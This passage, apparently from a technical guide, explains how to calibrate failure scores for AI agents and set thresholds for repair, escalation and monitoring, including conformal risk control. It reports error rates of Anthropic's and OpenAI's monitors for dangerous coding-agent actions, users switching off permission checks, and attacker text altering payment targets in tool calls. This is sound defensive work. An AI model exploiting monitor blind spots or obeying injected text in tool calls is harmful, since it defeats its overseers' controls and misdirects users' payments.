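| 0.60 to 0.85 | 124 | 0.70 | 60 | 48% |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 270 | 0.40 | 30 | 11% |
| Below 0.25 | 490 | 0.10 | 10 | 2% |

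The scores are too high throughout when read as probabilities. A reliability diagram plots the last column against the average score, and if the scores were calibrated, every point would fall on the diagonal.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective method for neural networks. The method converts a score $s$ into log odds, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, divides by a temperature $T$, and converts the result back into a probability, $q = \sigma(z/T)$, where σ is the logistic function. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, but no temperature changes a score of exactly 0.5. This makes the method unsuitable for the refund agent, whose runs fail much less than half the time at that score.

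Platt scaling is a logistic fit that also allows a shift. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives its formula as

$$q = \sigma(az + b),$$

where the operator fits $a$ and $b$ to the labelled runs. With $a = 1.3$ and $b = -1.25$, the four average scores in the table become 83%, 46%, 14% and 2%, close to the observed shares.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of failure. It goes through the runs in order of score and averages neighbouring groups whose failure rates are in the wrong order. If 12% of the runs scoring 0.40 to 0.45 failed, but only 8% of an equal number scoring 0.45 to 0.50, both groups get 10%. This can correct errors that don't follow a logistic curve, but *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) notes that it also adds variance, so the result depends more on which runs the operator labelled.

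In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on mathematics questions with five open models. Both generally reduced calibration error, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 labelled examples. However, 50 runs of a refund agent that fails 2% of the time would include about one failure, so an operator should count labelled failures as well as labelled runs. The fitted corrections could transfer from one dataset or model to another but not in the opposite direction.

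These methods normally keep the runs in the same order, although isotonic regression can add ties. A fixed threshold can still flag many more or fewer runs afterwards. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that temperature scaling doesn't change classification accuracy. This is because the most likely class stays the same, which for two classes means that no run crosses a threshold of 0.5, though runs can cross other thresholds.

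Vasudev and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for their critic and calibrated its probabilities with a separate temperature for each agent. For GLM-4.7 the temperature was 8.81, so the critic's raw probability had to reach 0.97 before the calibrated one reached 0.6. For MiniMax-M2.1 the temperature was 1.05, so the raw probability had to reach only about 0.60. Calibration cut interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7 and by 3% for MiniMax-M2.1.

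### Measuring calibration error

For a failure score, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar q_b - f_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ runs, $\bar q_b$ is their average predicted chance of failure and $f_b$ is the share that failed. The raw refund scores have an ECE of 0.15. Platt scaling lowers it to about 0.02, although a fair test would use runs that played no part in the fit. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.29 for the raw scores between 0.25 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues also report a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which suits an operator who worries mainly about missed failures.

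A score with a low ECE may not be useful. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares several scores for small coding agents. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, a calibrated token-probability score had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520, barely above chance. A score computed from the model's internal activations had a worse ECE (0.040) but a better AUROC (0.784).

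Comparing Brier scores would have shown that the activation score was better than the token-probability score. The Brier score is the average of $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of failure and $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so lower is better. The token-probability score got 0.230 and the activation score got 0.179. The agent succeeded on 35.6% of the tasks, and predicting that same chance of success for every run would give a Brier score of 0.229, about the same as the token-probability score's.

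### When a repair pays

Let $V$ be the value of a success compared with a failure, and $c$ the cost of one repair. If a run has a probability $q$ of failing, repair rescues it with probability $qρ$ and breaks it with probability $(1-q)β$. Repair pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss plus the cost:

$$q\rho V > (1-q)\beta V + c.$$

Moving the terms with $q$ to the left gives $q(\rho + \beta)V > \beta V + c$, so the threshold is

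$$q^* = \frac{\beta + c/V}{\rho + \beta}.$$

Suppose a correct refund is worth \$10 to the company and a repair costs \$0.50 in model calls and delay, so $c/V$ is 0.05. With ρ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.15/0.5, or 0.30, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.58 under the logistic fit. With ρ = 0.12, β = 0.56 and no repair cost, the threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.90. If a repair costs more than $ρV$, the threshold is above 1 and no run is worth repairing.

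In the first case, an operator who treated the raw score as a probability would set the alarm threshold at 0.30. This would flag hundreds of runs that have only about a one-in-ten chance of failing.

The formula is a special case of a rule from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan starts from a table of costs for each combination of action and true outcome. For repair, it looks like this:

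| | Run would fail | Run would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $V$ | 0 |
| Repair it | $(1-\rho)V + c$ | $\beta V + c$ |

Repairing a run that would succeed costs an extra $\beta V + c$. Repairing one that would fail saves $\rho V - c$. Elkan's threshold is the extra cost divided by the sum of the extra cost and the saving, which simplifies to the formula above.

Elkan warns that every entry in a cost table must be measured from the same baseline. In the table supplied with a widely used German credit dataset, refusing a loan cost 0 for a bad customer and 1 for a good one. But the bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two entries should be equal. Whoever made the table had apparently entered a repaid loan as 0 instead of as a gain, and then counted the lost profit on a refused good customer as a cost. An operator who enters 0 for every failure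 the detector catches makes a similar mistake, because the repair still costs money and may not work.

The rule also assumes that ρ and β are the same at every score. Runs with a very high score may be harder to rescue than borderline ones. The operator can check this by estimating ρ separately for high and low scores. Dubey and Vasudev and colleagues measured rescue and break rates for their own agents, and those rates may not apply to other agents.

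### Comparing three thresholds

The net gain from repair can also be calculated directly for each threshold. The table uses ρ = 0.4, β = 0.1 and $c/V$ = 0.05. It counts successes gained per 1,000 refund requests, minus 0.05 for each repair:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Net gain, 20% base failure rate | Net gain, 2% base failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50% | 2% | 32.6 | 0.6 |
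| 0.60 | 80% | 10% | 44 | −9 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 40% | 18.5 | −52 |

At a 20% failure rate, the middle threshold is the best of the three. Lowering it to 0.25 adds 270 alarms, but only 30 of them (11%) are on failing runs. That is below the 30% needed for repair to help, so the added alarms cause a net loss of 25.5 successes. Across all alarms at 0.25, 37% are still correct, because the alarms at higher scores are more accurate. To check that the threshold is in the right place, the operator therefore has to look at the runs added by the last reduction, not only at whether repair helps on average.

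At a 2% failure rate, $q^*$ is still 0.30, but a given score now means a much lower chance of failure. Elkan derived the correction for a changed base rate, and it is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the old and new failure rates. Going from 20% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 0.08. A chance of failure of 48% becomes 7%, and the raw score at which repair starts to pay rises from 0.58 to 0.90. The correction assumes that the scores of failing runs look as they did before, and likewise those of successful runs, which may be false if the agent improved by eliminating its most obvious failures.

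### Passing, repairing or escalating

A clerk can handle some cases better than an automatic repair can. Suppose that a clerk always gets the refund right but costs \$4 per case, or 0.4 of the value of a success. With the same repair as before, and measured in units of $V$, a run with failure probability $q$ is worth:

- $1 - q$ if the system passes it
- $0.85 - 0.5q$ if the system repairs it
- $0.6$ if the system escalates it.

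Passing is best up to $q$ = 0.30, repair between 0.30 and 0.50, and escalation above 0.50. The range for repair depends heavily on the clerk's cost:

| Cost per escalated case | Pass | Repair | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$2 | Below 0.20 | Never | Above 0.20 |
| \$4 | Below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| \$6 | Below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| \$7 | Below 0.30 | Above 0.30 | Never |

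With the worse repair (ρ = 0.12, β = 0.56) and a \$4 clerk, automatic repair is never the best choice. The system should pass runs below 0.40 and escalate the rest.

Letting a classifier decline to answer goes back at least to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs $c$, the classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above $1-c$, answer "no" when it is below $c$, and decline in between. An agent should instead escalate when the probability that its output is wrong is high, not when it is intermediate, because being sure that a refund is wrong doesn't provide the right refund.

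Chow's rule also shows that probabilities need to be accurate mainly near the threshold. If $c$ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The refund operator likewise needs accurate probabilities around 0.30 and 0.50, and the ECE can be a poor measure of accuracy there when nearly half the runs have a failure chance of about 2%.

### When reviewers can take only so many cases

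The calculation so far assumes that a clerk is always available. If the clerks have time for only 116 of each day's 1,000 requests, they should take the runs with the most to gain, which here are the 116 that score above 0.85. The system can repair the next 124, which score between 0.60 and 0.85. Escalation gains 100 successes at a cost equivalent to 46.4 successes, for a net gain of 53.6. Repair adds 11.4, bringing the total to 65, compared with only 44 from repairing all 240.

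The limit has raised the escalation threshold from a failure probability of 0.50 to about 0.73. At that threshold, escalating one more run would be worth \$5.16, while the clerk costs \$4, so the company would gain by paying up to \$5.16 per case for extra help.

When the stakes vary, the clerks should take the runs where escalation gains the most, which are not always those with the highest $q$. Compared with letting a run pass, escalation gains $qV$ minus the clerk's cost. If a clerk costs \$4 per case, escalating a run with a 50% chance of a \$200 error gains \$96 on average, while escalating one with a 90% chance of a \$20 error gains \$14.

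The number of cases sent for review at a fixed threshold changes with the failure rate. If a faulty update doubles the failure rate to 40% one day, the clerks receive 212 cases at the 0.85 threshold instead of 116. The operator needs a rule for the excess, such as raising the threshold for the day, repairing the overflow, or holding the payments until the next morning.

Having a model review the alarms first can keep the human workload small. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a restricted environment and need no approval. A reviewing model checks the other 720 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer alternative for 4 of these and stops to ask the user about the other 3. Under manual approval, the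 user would have had to review all 720 requests.

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor sent human reviewers about 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day, out of tens of millions of runs over roughly five months. That is a manageable load, but the figure doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed.

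### How frequent alarms affect reviewers

A reviewer who sees too many harmless alarms may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running many commands. Users approve 97% of these requests. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work, and one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command.

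Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The decline during sessions fits alarm fatigue, but it could also come from general tiredness, or because the testers who clicked fastest were the most likely to reach 50 requests. Testing for alarm fatigue directly would mean exposing groups of reviewers to different false alarm rates. Still, even the early figure of 17% is too low for an operator to assume that a human reviewer will catch most errors.

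How often people reject a request also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A refund clerk who has to work out the right amount would probably notice more errors than one who only approves the agent's amount.

A lower threshold can catch fewer failures if clerks pay less attention as alarms increase. Suppose a threshold of 0.85 produces 116 alarms a day, of which 100 are real errors, and clerks notice 80% of those errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 produces 240 alarms, of which 160 are real errors, but clerks notice only 40% of them. They then catch 64 errors a day instead of 80, while reviewing about twice as many alarms.

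People may also switch the monitor off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. The expected harm of a false alarm therefore includes the risk that the user will switch off the monitor and miss later alarms.

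OpenAI allowed for this in its automatic code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write the value of showing a possible bug to a developer as

$$P \cdot S - v - (1-P)\cdot F,$$

where $P$ is the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct finding saves, $v$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. The finding is worth showing when $P$ exceeds $(v + F)/(S + F)$. If a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, the threshold is 15/70, or 21%. These times are illustrative, and the researchers don't publish their own values for the costs. They chose to miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. In use, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

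### Unequal harms and separate thresholds

The basic formula treats all failures as equally bad, so higher stakes lower the threshold only to a point. As $V$ grows, $c/V$ shrinks towards 0 and the refund agent's threshold falls from 0.30 towards a limit of 0.20. It can't go lower because a broken run loses as much value as a rescued run saves.

In practice the two may differ. Let $H_f$ be the harm from the original failure and $H_b$ the harm when repair breaks a good run. The threshold becomes

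$$q^* = \frac{\beta H_b + c}{\rho H_f + \beta H_b}.$$

Suppose a failure is an irreversible overpayment of \$100, and a broken run is a delay that costs \$10. With the same ρ, β and \$0.50 repair, the threshold is 1.5/41, or about 4%, so even a run with a 95% chance of being fine is worth repairing.

Elkan gives an example in which the harm depends on the size of a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank \$20, refusing a legitimate one loses \$20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. These values imply that the bank should refuse a \$50 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 23%, and a \$1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents Chow's rule in a similar form, with a penalty for declining to predict that varies from case to case.

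Calculating a threshold for every request requires a cost for each one, so many operators will prefer a few fixed categories, each with its own threshold. Looking up an order again has a low cost and is unlikely to break anything. With ρ = 0.4, β = 0 and a cost of 0.01 of the value of a success, it is worthwhile once the failure probability reaches 2.5%. Cancelling a refund and starting again can annoy a customer whose refund was correct, so it needs a higher threshold.

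Claude Code uses categories of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the system always allows tools that only read or search, and allows edits to files inside the project because the user can review and reverse them. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A later update added actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

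The conversion to probabilities may also need to differ by category. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes separate Platt fits for different clusters of cases, since a single fit assumes that the score is miscalibrated in the same way everywhere. For example, a score of 0.7 might mean a 60% chance of failure before a payment and a 20% chance before a confirmation message. But each separate fit has fewer labelled runs.

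If the probabilities stay inaccurate, changing the thresholds can partly compensate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment when a score ranks cases well but its probabilities are too extreme. The refund operator could skip calibration, compute the net gain on labelled runs at every possible raw-score threshold, and choose the best. They would have to repeat this if the base failure rate changed.

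### Thresholds in deployed monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for monitors that check their coding agents for dangerous actions, such as deleting data without permission. These rates don't show how well a similar monitor would detect failed tasks, and they are measured per action rather than per run.

| Monitor | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
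| Anthropic, fast filter alone | 93.4% of real cases, 98.2% of synthetic data theft | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, filter and second check | 83% of real cases, 94.3% of synthetic data theft | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, Auto-review | 90.3% of synthetic cases of exceeding the user's request | About 0.9% of reviewed requests at most |

Anthropic instructs the fast filter to block uncertain cases, and a slower check with written-out reasoning then reviews only what the filter flagged. The full system misses 17% of the real cases, but there are only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Auto-review's false alarm rate in the last column is calculated from its 99.1% approval rate on real requests. Some of the denied requests may have been dangerous, so its true false alarm rate may be lower.

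Even a low false-alarm rate per action adds up over a run. If a run has 50 checked actions and errors are independent, a 0.4% rate leads to at least one blocked harmless action in 18% of runs, and an 8.5% rate does so in 99%. When Anthropic's system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way. A false alarm therefore does less harm than if every alarm ended the run, which lowers β in the cost formula and allows a lower threshold. The system stops and asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

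Neither company has published how harmful it considers a missed dangerous action relative to a false alarm, but the error rates imply a limit on that ratio. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions, Anthropic's second check lets through 104 more dangerous actions and removes about 81,000 false alarms. Ignoring the extra computation, the second check is worthwhile only if missing one dangerous action is less harmful than about 780 false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the figure is about 7,800.

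### When nobody can state the costs precisely

An operator can use the same reasoning to avoid naming an exact cost. Judging whether one wrong refund is worse than 5 unnecessary repairs, or worse than 50, is easier than putting a dollar value on a customer's trust. The answers give a range for the relative cost, and the operator can check whether the best threshold changes within it.

For the refund agent, suppose that ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, β between 0.05 and 0.15, and $c/V$ between 0.02 and 0.10. The formula then gives a $q^*$ anywhere from 0.13 to 0.56, which seems too wide to be useful. But the three thresholds in the earlier comparison give these net gains at a 20% failure rate:

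| Threshold | Most favourable values | Least favourable values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 47 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 71 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 69 | −42 |

For any values in these ranges, a threshold of 0.60 gives at most 4 fewer successes per 1,000 requests than the best of the three thresholds, while 0.25 could give 58 fewer. The operator can therefore pick 0.60 without settling the exact values, and spend any further effort on measuring the base failure rate, which matters more here. If that rate is 2%, a threshold of 0.60 reduces the number of successes even with ρ = 0.4 and β = 0.1.

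This approach fails when the range of possible harms is so wide that no threshold does reasonably well across it. The operator can instead set a maximum acceptable error rate, and some methods can enforce that limit without assuming the probabilities are accurate.

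## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error limit

An operator who can't quantify the harm from errors may still know how many are acceptable. The refund agent's operator might, for example, allow alarms on at most 5% of the runs that would succeed, and then use a calibration set to choose the threshold.

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. It limits how often one kind of error occurs, then makes the other as rare as possible. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) recommend it in *Neyman-Pearson classification* for cases where people can't agree on how bad each error is or find it morally unacceptable to weigh one against the other, as in some medical diagnoses.

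### Why the plain 5% cut-off is unreliable

The obvious method, essentially the one Dubey used, is to set the threshold so that 5% of the successful runs in the calibration set score above it. With 100 successful runs, the threshold is the 95th lowest score.

A different set of 100 runs would give a different threshold. The true false alarm rate falls between 2.6% and 10.2% for 90% of calibration sets, and exceeds 5% for 62% of them. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points from the class whose error rate they wanted to limit. The error rate exceeded the 5% limit for about half of the resulting thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better. A larger calibration set makes the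 overshoot smaller, but the chance of exceeding the limit stays close to one half.

### The binomial correction

The remedy is to leave fewer than 5% of the calibration runs above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores from successful runs, and the limit on false alarms is α. The true false alarm rate can exceed α only if at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fall below the point that separates the highest-scoring share α of all successful runs from the rest. Each score falls below that point with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of a bad threshold is at most

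$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}.$$

The operator chooses the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is no more than δ, the acceptable chance of a bad threshold. With δ = 5%, the limit holds with 95% confidence. The table compares the plain cut-off with the corrected one for a 5% limit:

| Successful runs | Runs above plain cut-off | Chance that plain cut-off breaks the limit | Runs above corrected cut-off | Average false alarm rate, corrected |
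|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 0 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 62% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 25 | 55% | 16 | 3.4% |
| 800 | 40 | 54% | 29 | 3.7% |

The safest choice is the highest score in the set, for which $v(n) = (1-\alpha)^n$. If even that is above δ, no score in the set will do, so the method needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

successful runs. At 95% confidence, this means 59 runs for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. At 90% confidence, 45 runs are enough for a 5% limit.

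A smaller calibration set requires a higher corrected threshold, so the detector misses more failures. On the refund agent's illustrative ROC curve, the average false alarm rates in the table correspond to catching about 42% of failures with 59 calibration runs and 56% with 800. An operator who knew the exact threshold for a 5% false alarm rate would catch 61%.

Tong and colleagues split the protected class in half to keep these runs separate from the ones that trained the score, so a 5% limit would require 118 successful runs. That many are easy to collect from an agent that usually succeeds, but a lung cancer data set that Tong, Xia and colleagues discuss had only 31 patients in the protected class. They remove the minimum sample size by assuming that the data follow normal distributions, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. The assumption would be doubtful for stated confidence,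 which takes only a few distinct values.

Even without that assumption, scores with many ties need care because the guarantee covers only alarms on scores strictly above the threshold. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests early-warning monitors for agents, the original comparison used too few decimal places, so scores equal to the threshold counted as alarms. This inflated the false alarm rate of several monitors.

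### When the limit only has to hold on average

Some methods, such as *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, need only 19 successful runs for a 5% error limit. If the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, a new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it, because the new run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking.

That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 19 runs, 38% of calibration sets give a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 5%, and for 14% of sets the rate is above 10%. An operator who sets one threshold and keeps it for a year is left with that threshold's rate, even if it is well above 5%. The average is more useful to a company that sets separate thresholds for hundreds of agents, because the overshoots and undershoots roughly cancel out.

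*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction for monitors of language models. Control with high probability is the stronger guarantee, and it typically requires a more conservative threshold and more calibration data.

### Conformal risk control

The operator may care more about wrong refunds that reach customers than about false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for limiting the average of almost any loss, where a loss is a number measuring how bad the result is for one case. The method extends conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to build sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

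Let λ measure how cautious the system is, so that a larger λ means a lower alarm threshold. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on $n$ calibration cases and $B$ the largest possible loss. The method picks

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\},$$

the least cautious setting that meets the condition. The term $B/(n+1)$ treats the next request as one more case with the worst possible loss.

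Suppose the refund operator wants at most 5% of requests to end in a wrong refund that raised no alarm. The loss is 1 for such a refund and 0 for everything else, and the calibration set has 100 labelled requests. The condition becomes (losses + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05, so the threshold may let through at most 4 wrong refunds, since 5 would give 6/101, or 5.9%. If thresholds of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35 let through 10, 4 and 1 wrong refunds (illustrative figures), the operator chooses 0.60, the highest threshold that meets the limit.

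The guarantee is an average over both the calibration set and the next case. Angelopoulos and colleagues show what this looks like in practice with a model that marks polyps in medical images. They set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels it missed, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so something like 45% of the splits must have gone over 10%. (Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.)

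The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss on any case. A loss that counts wrong refunds let through meets this requirement, because lowering the threshold can only catch more of them. The failure rate after repair doesn't meet it, because repair can break correct outputs. With a rescue chance of 0.4 and a break chance of 0.1, the refund agent's final failure rate would fall from 16.2% at a threshold of 0.85 to 14.4% at 0.60, then rise to 15.0% at 0.35. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise with more caution, the formula can miss its target by almost any amount. One fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this works well only if the loss hardly ever rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develop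 more general versions.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the threshold breaks the error limit. A low p-value is evidence that the threshold stays within the limit, and the operator may use any threshold that passes.

The procedure has to control the probability of passing even one bad threshold. A Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates would require a p-value below 0.25% for each. With 100 calibration cases and a 5% limit, even a threshold with no losses has a p-value of 0.6%, so no threshold would pass. Fixed-sequence testing is usually better. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, normally from most to least cautious, tests each at the full 5% significance level, and stops at the first that fails.

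For the refund agent, the procedure tests the thresholds in the order 0.35, 0.60, 0.85. At 0.35, one loss in 100 gives a p-value of 3.7% under an exact binomial test, so the threshold passes. At 0.60, four losses give a p-value of 44%, so the threshold fails and the procedure stops. Conformal risk control would have accepted 0.60 on the same data. The stronger guarantee therefore raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, although testing more closely spaced thresholds would probably find one between 0.35 and 0.60 that passes with fewer false alarms.

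| Method | Error it can limit | The limit holds | Smallest set for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial correction | False alarms | For at least 95% of calibration sets | 59 successful runs |
| Conformal risk control | A bounded loss that more caution never increases | On average over calibration sets | 19 runs |
| Learn-then-Test | Any bounded loss | For at least 95% of calibration sets | 59 runs, if none has a loss |

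(The last row assumes a yes-or-no loss and 95% confidence.)

Conformal risk control suits an operator who has few labels, or who sets many thresholds and cares about the total error across them. Learn-then-Test is better when one threshold will stay in use and a bad one would do serious harm. It can also test combinations of settings, such as an alarm threshold and a limit on attempts.

Wang and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set two thresholds on a reasoning model's confidence. The model stops reasoning when its confidence is high enough to answer, or when its confidence stays low, because the problem is then probably too hard for it. On competition mathematics problems, the method met the accuracy target with every confidence score they compared, because the guarantee holds even when the score is poor. But with one poorly calibrated score, the model reasoned for longer than the target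 required, and with stated confidence, accuracy could be adjusted only in coarse steps.

All three methods assume that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in the agent or its customers can break that assumption. The guarantee covers only one decision per run, so a monitor that checks every step needs either a single score for the whole run, such as the highest step score, or a method designed for repeated checks.

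### When too many outputs are wrong

A limit on errors can be out of reach however good the statistics are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple test. Let μ be the share of outputs that are wrong, and α the largest acceptable share of wrong outputs among those the system releases. In the best case, everything the system withholds is wrong. If it withholds a share $w$, the released outputs have an error rate of $(\mu - w)/(1-w)$, and keeping this at or below α requires

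$$w \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 20% of outputs wrong and a 5% limit, the system must withhold at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of outputs. For the refund agent, a perfect detector could meet the limit by withholding 158 wrong refunds per 1,000, which leaves 42 among the 842 released. Kotte presents this minimum as a constraint on methods that make no assumptions about the data, but it applies to any method that only chooses which outputs to release. Repair can avoid it by correcting wrong outputs.

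An imperfect detector has to withhold more outputs than a perfect one. At a threshold of 0.60, the refund detector misses 40 failures. These are 4% of all requests, which met the 5% limit in the conformal example, but 5.3% of the outputs it releases, which is slightly over the limit. An operator therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to all requests or only to released outputs. Linear interpolation between points on the refund agent's ROC curve suggests that the detector would have to withhold about 26% of outputs to reduce the error rate among released refunds to 5%.

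Kotte tested these limits on structured tasks such as extracting names or fields from text, with six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 716 settings combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and an error limit of at most 20%. The most successful statistical bound could certify a threshold in only 80 of them. No certified threshold broke its limit on the test data in the main run, and across five random splits 1 in 409 did. (Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it tests thresholds in sequence and promises high probability, as Learn-then-Test does.)

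The high base error rates explain much of this. Averaged over five models, 80% of answers to one set of open questions were wrong, so a 10% limit would require withholding at least 78% of all answers. The average loss was only 3% for filling in fields in a structured data format, so a 10% limit there requires withholding nothing. Combining several confidence scores into one didn't certify any setting that the individual scores could not. Operators should therefore measure the base error rate before working on the threshold, since a high rate calls for a better agent or a looser limit.

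### A separate limit for each kind of field

An overall error limit can hold while the system fails badly on a small group of cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents' tool calls. A payment call might have fields for the recipient's account, the amount and a message. Text from a web page or an email can legitimately influence the message, but it should not determine the account. The paper counts a field as violated if such text has changed its value against the user's intent, and the system makes an error when it lets a violated field through.

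If a share $p_r$ of all fields has role $r$ and every error happens in that role, an overall error limit of α allows an error rate of $\alpha/p_r$ there. Targets, the paper's term for fields that determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of the fields in the tests, so a 1% overall limit could allow errors in about 8% of them. On one benchmark, a system with a 10% overall limit let through violated fields at an overall rate of only 2.9%, yet it let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

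Tightening the overall limit to $\alpha p_r$ would protect the role but block far more harmless fields elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control to each role separately, giving each its own threshold and limit. Across six models, a 1% limit on targets gave error rates of 0.0% to 0.3%. These figures come from a diagnostic score that uses the attacker's text, which a live system wouldn't have. A score without that information had an AUROC of only 0.71 on targets, but with a 2% limit it also kept errors at or below 0.3%.

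The weaker score did mean that the protection left many more tasks unfinished. When the system rejected every flagged call, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% without any protection. When it instead restored flagged fields to trusted values, they completed 25.2%. These rates are estimates from replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not try another approach after a block.

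Each role also needs enough calibration data. With $n_r$ calibration fields for a role, the lowest limit that conformal risk control can enforce is $1/(n_r+1)$. Targets had 145 to 531 fields per model, which is enough for a 1% limit. Credentials such as passwords had only 0 to 22, so the researchers pooled them with targets and commands. The pooled 1% limit doesn't guarantee 1% for credentials alone. A separate 1% limit with 95% confidence would need about 300 credential fields, the same number as for successful runs, but all six models together had about 91.

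Several fields from one run may also share the same problem, so 300 fields can contain less information than 300 independent cases. Rahman and colleagues recommend using one field of each role per run, or scoring the run by its worst field in that role. An operator who calibrates on the steps of a run as if they were separate runs also overestimates the amount of independent data.

The refund operator could use such groups for different types of request. Suppose there are five types, each with a 5% false alarm limit, and all five limits must hold together with 95% confidence. Each type then gets a δ of 1%, which requires 90 successful runs per type, or 450 in total, compared with 59 for a single overall limit.

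### When no threshold qualifies

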